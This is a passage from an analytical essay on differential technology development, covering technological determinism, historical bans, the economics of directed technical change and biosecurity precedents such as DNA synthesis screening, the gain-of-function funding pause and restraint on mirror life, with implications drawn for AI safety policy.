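Simultaneous invention also doesn't show that the date was fixed. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have invented the process. But both men needed electricity to make aluminium, and a change in its price could have delayed or hastened both. Policies can act on shared conditions like this one. Barnett and colleagues calculate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They treat this interval as short, but it is longer than the 18-month takeoff in Gan's racing model.

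Wars and political divisions provide better evidence, because they cut scientists off from one another for reasons unrelated to any particular invention. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he learned from a Soviet colleague that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. However, it is far from clear that the end of this isolation greatly improved mathematics as a whole. The most important results may already have crossed the Iron Curtain, or both sides may have found them independently.

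Some writers go further and argue that the order itself is fixed. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites ancient societies on different continents whose inventions converged on a set order. Barnett and colleagues similarly point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids and the number zero. But the Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. A list of shared inventions leaves out differences in timing, which can last for centuries and in this case helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs.

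### Inventions that came late

People who think technology could have developed differently point to inventions that seem to have been possible long before they appeared. Their best-known example is the wheeled suitcase, but people thought of putting wheels on luggage long before the Moon landing, contrary to the usual story. Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024) shows that inventors were exploring wheels for heavy trunks in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1867, a painter named Louis Ransom patented a cylindrical trunk that travellers could roll along the ground.

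Demand for wheeled suitcases came late. Travellers had porters and luggage carts, and many men thought they ought to carry their own bags. Bernard Sadow's wheeled suitcase of 1972 was also top-heavy and hard to turn. Wheels became standard after more women began travelling alone and an airline pilot, Robert Plath, designed a better case that flight crews adopted. The example is therefore good evidence that customs can delay a technology for a century after someone has thought of it, but it does little to show that people overlook obvious ideas.

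The manned balloon is harder to interpret. People apparently flew hot-air paper lanterns before AD 200, yet nobody flew in a hot-air balloon until 1783. Cloth may have been too expensive, since a balloon big enough to carry people needs roughly 600 square yards of it. The Montgolfier brothers were also racing a rival, Jacques Charles, as Distillations' *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air* recounts, so the balloon can appear on lists of both late and simultaneous inventions. Perhaps hot-air balloons had been possible for centuries and something about France in the 1780s prompted people to build them. Charles used hydrogen, which chemists had identified only in 1766, so his version could not have come much earlier.

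Other delays look less surprising once someone identifies the missing prerequisite. The Roots of Progress' *Why did it take so long* collects possible explanations. The wheel may have had to wait for metal tools that could make a smooth axle, and the steam-powered toy of ancient Greece produced too little turning force to be useful. People choose these examples for their striking delays, and the telephone for its striking coincidence, so neither kind of list can show how much of technology's timing was open to change.

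Early choices can also have lasting effects, which economists call path dependence. Sandberg notes that the first technology to arrive may attract most of the investment, set the standard and shape the regulations that later ones must follow. Neural networks, for instance, benefited because graphics chips made for video games happened to suit the arithmetic involved. Companies then designed new chips for neural networks, which made it harder for methods that need different hardware to compete.

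Clancy weighs these arguments in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* and concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited. He thinks policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major ones tend to appear eventually. This is a judgement based on many separate lines of research, and it is almost exactly what the third premise requires.

### Attempts to hold technologies back

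Sandberg's survey of bans includes two successes in which countries acted before a weapon was ready. The United States seeded clouds to try to make rain during the Vietnam War, with limited and unreliable results. A 1977 convention prohibited military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and nobody has made weather modification useful in war since. In 1995 a United Nations protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross said this was the first time a military weapon had been banned before its use in battle since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. Interest in blinding lasers now appears low, although developers have produced weapons that dazzle people, which may partly get round the rule.

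Two of the failures involved software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read encrypted messages. But anyone could send the code abroad over the internet, and Barnett and colleagues report that the effort collapsed within five years. File sharing likewise survived prosecutions around the world that the entertainment industry supported. Sandberg thinks innovation in file sharing slowed because a substitute technology, streaming, gave people films and music cheaply and conveniently.

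Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work, though none he examined worked perfectly. They can succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved.

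The successful bans are weaker evidence than they appear, because few people badly wanted what they prohibited. Sandberg judges most bans by whether they held, not by how much time they gained, so the failures may be less complete than he suggests. For differential development, a ban that collapses after five years still succeeds if the protection arrives in the fourth. US secrecy orders on patents come closest to showing a lasting delay, because they reduced later invention and commercial use even after officials had lifted them.

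Restrictions can also delay useful research more than misuse. Sandberg notes that researchers and businesses are easier to deter than criminals, because they usually want to stay within the law. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs' effects, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and ways to make them. A poorly designed restriction on AI could similarly stop universities from studying dangerous models without stopping the people who misuse them.

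### How frontier AI compares

In some ways, training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than writing encryption software, because it takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is expensive and hard to hide. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could control AI through its suppliers. The United States took a similar approach to online gambling in 2006, when it stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites without outlawing the gambling itself. This prevented a large market from growing up around American customers.

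AI meets Sandberg's other conditions much less well. Demand for it is enormous, and the leading developers are only months apart and answer to more than one government. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is harder to control because, like encryption software, it is easy to copy.

A few key governments might slow frontier AI development for a while if they agreed to, but they could not keep a capability rare for long once developers had achieved it. The time available for protective work runs from when a developer first foresees a dangerous capability until cheap copies are widespread.

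### The argument that AI's future is already written

Barnett and colleagues make the strongest determinist case about AI. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that societies can refuse a technology only when a good substitute exists or when its advantages take a long time to appear. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Human cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so it is too early to learn much from its absence so far. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else does the same job. Many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

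Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will be at least as hard to refuse. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They say the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

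This is a serious argument against the hope that AI will permanently assist workers without replacing them. It is much less convincing as evidence that the order of technologies is fixed. Two people discovered aluminium smelting in the same year, but that does not show that smelting had to come before the jet engine. Nuclear weapons are also a mixed example, since only nine countries have them after eighty years. Sandberg attributes non-proliferation's success more to political pressure than to legal restrictions, and this pressure has worked on many countries that could have built a bomb.

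Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. If governments can delay some technologies more than others, they can change the order in which technologies arrive. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to help accelerate automation, which would be pointless if the date of automation were fixed.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that differential development is achievable and that total determinism is wrong. Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated and so able to choose its path deliberately. That may be true in the long run, but it helps little if dangerous AI arrives before better coordination does. The case for changing the order of technologies requires only some power over timing, which Mechanize's own argument allows.

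### What a few months are worth

Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought its goal forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was part of an arms race. With AI, a realistic change in timing might be a matter of months.

The value of those months depends on how dangerous they are. Suppose a defence will arrive a year after the danger, and a funder can shorten that gap by three months. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one during the gap falls from 1% to about 0.75%. If the risk is 5% a month, the chance falls from 46% to 37%. Gan's full-speed scenario is closer to the second case, since three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff. A month gained then is worth far more than a month gained today, unless the month gained today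 is in work that researchers can't speed up later.

Competition limits how much delay any one developer can cause. If the leader pauses for six months and its closest rival is three months behind, the world gets the new capability only three months late. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival had been relying on the leader's published results. By contrast, when nobody else is working on a safeguard, a funder who speeds up that work by six months gives the world the safeguard a full six months sooner.

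Finishing a safeguard sooner can be worthwhile even if nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If there is a 60% chance that the danger will come before the safeguard, finishing the safeguard three months earlier reduces expected exposure by up to 1.8 months. The reduction is smaller if the gap between the danger and the safeguard might have been shorter than three months, or if the safeguard takes longer to install than to develop.

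## What economics shows about steering innovation

A funder who wants a safeguard three months sooner needs to know how to speed up its development and how much that would cost. Economists have studied such questions mainly in energy and medicine, where governments have tried to steer research for decades. Their main theory, directed technical change, explains how prices, policy and research funding change the direction of innovation.

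### Researchers who follow profit

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that makes its goods from clean and dirty inputs. Each year every scientist chooses a sector and tries to improve one of its machines. Success earns a one-year patent, so scientists go wherever they expect more profit. They compare the sectors like this:

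clean profit ÷ dirty profit = relative chance of success × price effect × market-size effect × productivity effect.

The price effect draws scientists towards the less advanced sector, whose output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. The market-size effect draws them towards the sector that employs more people, because they can sell more machines there. The productivity effect draws them towards the sector that is already more advanced, because inventions build on earlier ones, and making a good machine 10% better is worth more than making a poor one 10% better.

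The balance between these effects depends on how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If dirty inputs become 1% dearer relative to clean ones, buyers shift the mix towards clean inputs by about ε%. When ε is above 1, the sector that is ahead attracts the research and gets further ahead. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the comparison reduces to roughly

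clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where α is machines' share of production costs.

Suppose α is one-third, ε is 3 and clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones. A scientist can then expect only about 40% as much profit from working on clean machines as on dirty ones, so all scientists work on dirty machines. A subsidy that raised clean profits by a little over 150% would move them all to clean machines. If their work improves clean machines by 2% a year, those machines catch up in about 35 years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research is more profitable without it. If the government waits ten years before starting, dirty machines improve by another 22%, and the subsidy has to last 45 years instead of 35.

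A temporary subsidy does not always work this well. With α at one-third, the model gives these results:

| How well clean inputs replace dirty ones | Where scientists go without a subsidy | Effect of a large temporary subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Very well (ε of 1.5 or more) | The leading sector | Research stays clean and dirty production stops growing |
| Fairly well (ε between 1 and 1.5) | The leading sector | Research stays clean but dirty production keeps growing |
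| Badly, because people need both (ε below 1) | The lagging sector | No lasting effect on research |

In the middle case, dirty production keeps growing partly because progress in clean technology also makes dirty machines cheaper to build. In *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017) estimated ε from data on 26 countries and found it significantly above 1. A value above 1 is enough for a temporary subsidy to redirect research, but not necessarily enough to produce the result in the first row.

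Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both taxing pollution and subsidising clean research. A government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it too high, because the tax would need to redirect research as well as limit today's emissions.

### Fuel prices and patents

American inventors applied for 10 solar-energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis had pushed up energy prices. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test how much prices drive energy research. He measured energy patents as a share of all patents to remove changes that affected every field, and used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors had to build on. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, summarises the result for 11 technologies as a long-run increase in energy patenting of about 3.5% for a 10% rise in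 energy prices, with more than half of the effect coming within five years.

Annual solar patents peaked at 367 in 1977 and had fallen to 208 by 1981, the year energy prices peaked. Popp attributes this early fall to diminishing returns, because later inventors were less likely to cite the newer energy patents, which suggests they found less in them to build on. In a 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, he adds that part of the first wave probably came from ideas inventors already had, rather than new research, and that high energy prices made those ideas worth bringing to market.

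A study of one country's energy prices can't easily rule out other causes, since much else changed in the 1970s. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, addressed this problem by comparing firms in the car industry that face different fuel taxes because they sell in different countries. They followed 3,412 firms from 1986 to 2005 and calculated a separate fuel price for each, based on where it had patented before the study began. They counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most of the worthless ones.

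Firms facing a 10% higher fuel price filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Given its standard error, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. The study also found the inertia that the theory predicts. Firms with a 10% larger stock of combustion-engine patents went on to file nearly 6% more of them, but only 1.4% more patents on clean cars.

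Aghion and colleagues call inventions that make combustion engines burn less fuel "grey". These inventions cut emissions per mile but also make dirty cars cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them. A higher fuel price encouraged grey inventions much less than clean ones.

The form of a policy affects what people invent as well as how much. Popp describes an American rule under which most new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Engineers made the scrubbers cheaper but no better at removing sulphur dioxide, because no plant gained anything by exceeding 90%. A 1990 law then let plants trade a limited number of pollution permits. Inventors filed fewer scrubber patents after that, but the scrubbers improved, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95%. ITIF's *What do we know about environmental innovation* (2019) cites another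 study in which market-based policies consistently encouraged innovation and other policies did not. ITIF adds that correcting prices isn't enough and that clear performance standards also matter.

### Paying scientists to change direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, sometimes invites applications on topics it wants scientists to study. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to find out how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, and Myers judged how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier work by comparing the words used in both.

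Few scientists moved far from their existing research to apply for funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer mattered much less. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers, who wrote the study, describes this as a small change of direction.

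Targeted grants can still be worth these costs. Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra expense. But a funder should expect most of the work to come from people already close to the topic. Someone who wants better screening of DNA orders, for example, would do well to start with people who already write screening software, because persuading a cancer biologist to switch would cost far more.

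Public money also affects what companies invent. The effect is hard to measure because governments may give more to fields that are already about to succeed. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until the money runs out, so luck largely decides which applications near the cut-off succeed, and some research areas receive more money than expected. An extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the agency had paid to study.

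Studies of energy research find much weaker effects. Popp estimated in a 1999 draft that it took over $100 million of extra federal research money to produce one more private patent. Aghion and colleagues were surprised to find that public spending on energy-efficient transport had no significant effect on clean car patents.

Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Popp looked for patents in the same technology in the same year or the next, when the government was shifting its funding towards long-term research. Azoulay and colleagues traced grants to papers and papers to patents, over any length of time and for any disease. If public research produces benefits slowly and in unexpected fields, a study limited to quick results in one field will miss most of them. That would strengthen the general case for science funding, but it is less encouraging for differential development,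 which needs a particular protection by a particular time.

Withholding public money does not reliably slow a field that other people want to fund. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which stopped most federal work on embryonic stem cells. Sandberg notes that private funders continued to support the research, and that American states added their own money to keep it from moving abroad.

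### Solar power and Operation Warp Speed

Governments sometimes go beyond grants and taxes by choosing a specific goal and funding whatever mix of research, production and purchasing will reach it. Economists call this mission-oriented policy. It has worked for solar power over decades and for Covid-19 vaccines within months.

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellites were among its first uses. Governments funded solar research after the 1973 oil crisis. Later, Germany and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity so that people would install panels that were still too expensive to compete. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time cumulative output has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by 89%. The early doublings cost little because going from 1,000 panels to 2,000 means buying only 1,000 more.

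This pattern does not prove that the purchases caused the price to fall, because research, cheaper silicon and better manufacturing would have lowered it somewhat anyway. But without public support, few people would have bought the early panels, so manufacturers would have had little reason to build large factories. The support also lasted long enough for solar power to compete without it in many places, as the theory predicts when a clean product is a good substitute for a polluting one.

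The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, and American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine that December. The programme backed several vaccines at once, promised to buy doses in advance and paid companies to prepare for mass production before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies could therefore overlap steps they normally take one after another. If a vaccine failed its trial, the government would lose the money spent on producing it, but the other vaccines would not be delayed.

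The programme moved so fast because much of the science already existed. Researchers had worked on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades and had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, two months before the government announced the programme. As with the first wave of solar patents, a sudden rise in demand led inventors to finish ideas that were nearly ready. An emergency programme can shorten the last stage of development, but only if someone has already funded the earlier stages.

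The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are less useful precedents, partly because of the huge budgets and arms races that Sandberg mentions. Each also had a single customer, the government that paid for it, which cared much more about speed than cost. Nobody else had to adopt the result, and it was obvious whether the project had worked, because the bomb exploded and the astronauts came home. A defence against the misuse of AI may have to be cheap enough for thousands of organisations to install, and they may not know whether it works until someone attacks them.

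### What carries over to AI

A fuel tax can steer a whole industry because every car maker's customers buy fuel. There is no comparable price that could steer AI developers toward safety. A tax on computing power would make safety research more expensive along with everything else that uses it. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would be closer to a fuel tax, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, so the incentive would be weakest for the worst harms.

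Regulators could set safety standards instead, but the history of scrubbers suggests a problem. If a rule requires models to refuse 90% of dangerous requests on a fixed test, developers have a reason to find cheaper ways of reaching 90% and no reason to go further. A rule that rewarded each further reduction in risk would be better, but regulators would need a way to measure the risk.

Whether a temporary subsidy would have a lasting effect depends on the kind of protection. A narrow model that only reads scans can replace a general-purpose agent in a hospital, so it resembles a clean input that can substitute for a dirty one. Enough early support might make narrow models permanently cheaper. This becomes less likely if general-purpose models improve at every task at once, since a narrow model then has to compete with a product that the whole industry is improving.

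Alignment looks more like a complement to capabilities, because customers want a model that is both capable and well behaved. Companies therefore have some reason to work on alignment when it falls behind, at least on the failures customers notice. In the theory, a temporary subsidy for a complement has no lasting effect, because when it ends, researchers return to the other sector until that sector catches up. That would be a disappointing result for climate policy, but it could be enough for differential development, which needs protective technology to be ahead only while the danger is greatest.

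The theory works best when progress in one sector does little to advance the other. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for some spillover, as long as the clean sector can keep advancing on its own once it is far enough ahead. Safety research may not meet that condition, since much of it requires studying capable models. Some of its products also resemble grey inventions. Training from human feedback, for example, may have made chatbots more popular as well as better behaved.

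Time may be the biggest difference. Popp's estimates imply that only about a quarter of the response to an energy price rise comes within 18 months, the length of the entire takeoff in Gan's racing model. AI research may well respond faster, because a company can move computers between projects in a day. Moving people takes longer, if Myers's results for medical scientists apply to AI researchers. This would matter less if AI systems did most of the research, since a developer could assign copies of the same system to a new topic. Until then, anyone who expects a short takeoff has good reason to fund early the training of researchers and the development of ideas that an emergency programme could use later.

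The studies also cover industries with many firms. In the car data, the ten companies with the most clean patents held only 36% of those patents. In AI, a few companies do most of the research on frontier models, and they choose its direction partly to win a race, so an average over thousands of firms is a poor guide to how they would respond to a tax or a subsidy. But a government could negotiate with each of them about how much compute to devote to safety, which it could hardly do with 3,412 firms.

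Public grants have less influence over AI companies than over medicine, where the NIH funded 28% of American research in 2008. An extra $10 million would barely change the direction of a leading AI company. The same sum could give ten researchers an extra $1 million a year each, which is Myers's early estimate of what it costs to change a researcher's direction slightly. In a neglected field such as DNA screening, ten more researchers might be a large share of the people working on the problem.

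## Precedents in biosecurity and other fields

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of synthetic DNA, more than twenty years after the first warnings. With so few people in the field, ten more would make a difference to DNA screening. Other attempts to keep protection ahead of biological danger have also moved slowly, and the reasons can help in judging how similar efforts in AI might go.

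### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen's properties. The controversial kind makes the pathogen more dangerous, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams reported making a bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

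The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH let ten of them resume before lifting it in December 2017. After that, a panel at the health department had to review the riskiest proposals before the NIH could fund them, but by early 2022 it had reviewed only three. The pause delayed a few experiments by up to three years, and the government used that time mainly to write rules. Sandberg argues that funders should treat such research as a reason to speed up protection, especially vaccines that work against the whole class of pathogens under study, but nobody tied the pause to a programme of that kind.

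A stricter policy for reviewing pathogen research was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, but the White House missed the deadline. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the steps the agency took in the meantime to end or suspend projects. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

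The new policy came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain research abroad, according to the health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Researchers, their institutions and the funding agency must each confirm that a project falls outside the prohibited categories, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous work. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the old rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research could lead to. A list is easier to follow, but it does not cover unlisted dangers.

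The policy covers only federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology, but that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous projects.

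Critics worry that the policy will also delay protection. Infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026) that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR replies that researchers are still allowed to develop vaccines and other medical countermeasures. The disagreement is partly about how often experiments with enhanced pathogens change which vaccines people make. If they rarely do, the policy delays a danger with little loss of protection.

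### Screening DNA orders

In DNA synthesis, the protective technology existed almost from the start. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace concern about misuse to 2002, when American scientists showed they could make poliovirus without a natural sample. By then at least one company was already screening orders, and it agreed to test early screening software after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

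In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that scientists with federal funding buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it easily and would not need a new regulator. They issued it in 2010 and did not revise it until 2023. A funding rule was due to start in April 2025, but the new administration withdrew the order it was based on and asked for a replacement. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the board's recommendation.

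Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found most companies complying with voluntary screening. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, find that smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently in 2024, and IFP reports that tests of the industry keep finding gaps.

IFP argues that DNA suppliers have weak incentives to screen. The supplier pays for the checks, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have been infected. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the risk seems remote to suppliers. Investigators would also struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, which matters more as DNA gets cheaper. AI assistance cut this to $1.18 in one study, but even a cheap check puts a supplier at a disadvantage if its competitors skip it.

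Many suppliers have therefore asked for regulation. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The November policy is a big improvement for the buyers it covers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools, whereas the 2024 rule let suppliers vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised. Scientists who break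 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. Two bills before Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure that NIST would get enough money for the work. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that manufacturers need not buy back those already in use.

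It is unclear how much protection screening gives when only some gene-synthesis suppliers do it. In IFP's model, a would-be attacker may give up, get caught or find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening by a few suppliers has little benefit in the model, but the benefit rises rapidly once more than 50–60% of them screen. IFP therefore aims for 80% by 2030. It estimates that about 25% of the world's roughly 200 suppliers are in the United States, 11% in the European Union and 33% in China. Universal screening in the United States and the European Union would cover only 36% of suppliers, and adding China would bring the total to 69%, still short of the target.

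A rule for buyers can reach further than a rule for suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies would have to screen orders if Congress required it for every sale in the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. The EU is considering its own mandate, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. China has no national guidance on screening, though some of its largest suppliers have joined an industry group whose members screen orders.

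IFP's model also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. Certification makes this secrecy hard to keep, because honest customers have to know which suppliers are certified. A national mandate avoids the problem by covering every supplier in the country.

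Screening may also become less effective as biology and AI advance. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a funder of this work. They expect better tools to keep screening useful but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped being robust enough. That is sensible, since IFP itself describes screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and other defences.

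### Vaccines, early detection and cleaner air

A vaccine can exist for years without protecting anyone. In 2005 Canadian government scientists reported that an experimental Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys. Few companies saw a market for it, and nobody had begun human trials when Ebola started spreading in West Africa. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. A 2015 trial in Guinea showed that the vaccine worked very well, but the epidemic had already peaked.

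Vaccines that protect against a whole family of viruses would help most, because manufacturers could make them before anyone knew which strain would spread. American policy on them has been erratic. In May 2025 the government announced a $500 million programme for broad vaccines made by an older method, which uses whole inactivated viruses. Three months later it began winding down 22 projects, worth almost as much, on messenger-RNA vaccines, which are quicker to redesign for a new virus.

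Operation Warp Speed showed that a committed buyer can shorten the final stages of vaccine development, but it did not solve distribution. According to IFP, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate Covid-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. A pathogen would keep spreading while each country secured the permits, factories and public trust it needed.

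Early detection makes every later response more useful. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it at one-sixteenth of the size. In 2013 Israeli officials found poliovirus in sewage and vaccinated children in time to prevent any cases of paralysis. The United States did not set up its national system for monitoring disease in wastewater until September 2020, months after Covid-19 had spread across the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as still unable to detect and respond to some classes of threat.

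Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified, so they can protect people without advance warning of an outbreak. Ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia seemed to reduce measles in 1941, but later trials had mixed results, partly because children also caught diseases outside the classroom. The main American society for ventilation engineers did not publish a standard for controlling airborne infections until 2023. Builders can ignore it unless a local code adopts it, and many landlords have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits tenants and the people they meet.

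*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, response and recovery as ways to discourage an attack as well as survive one. That gives governments a military reason to pay for them. The deterrence argument has limits, since accidents can't be deterred and some attackers may not care how well a country recovers. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's uses in biosecurity as to the threats it creates. AI may greatly speed up vaccine design, but it will do less to get landlords to buy air filters.

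### Restraint on mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but known life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts a December 2024 warning in *Science* from an international group of scientists that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The bacteria might also spread widely, because they would have few natural predators.

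The warning was unusual because some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves and then decided against it. They believe no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Funders responded quickly. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. It also reports that the World Health Organization explained in February 2026 why mirror life could cause catastrophic harm.

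Restraint is fairly easy here because nobody sells mirror bacteria and few careers depend on them. It is harder with the research leading up to them. Mirror-image proteins, for example, might make good drugs because they last longer in the body. Biologists are also trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and combining the two lines of work could make a mirror cell possible. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

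Scientists disagree about how far restrictions on mirror-life research should extend, and *Mirror Life* (2025) describes two articles on the question in *Nature* that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, followed by stronger government action. It also suggests more discussion of how to regulate the technologies that make mirror life possible. So far there are promises but no binding international ban. This restraint has probably delayed the creation of mirror bacteria, though nobody can say by how much, since it was still many years away. No defence is being developed that would be ready if someone broke the promises.

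### Locks, encryption and refrigerants

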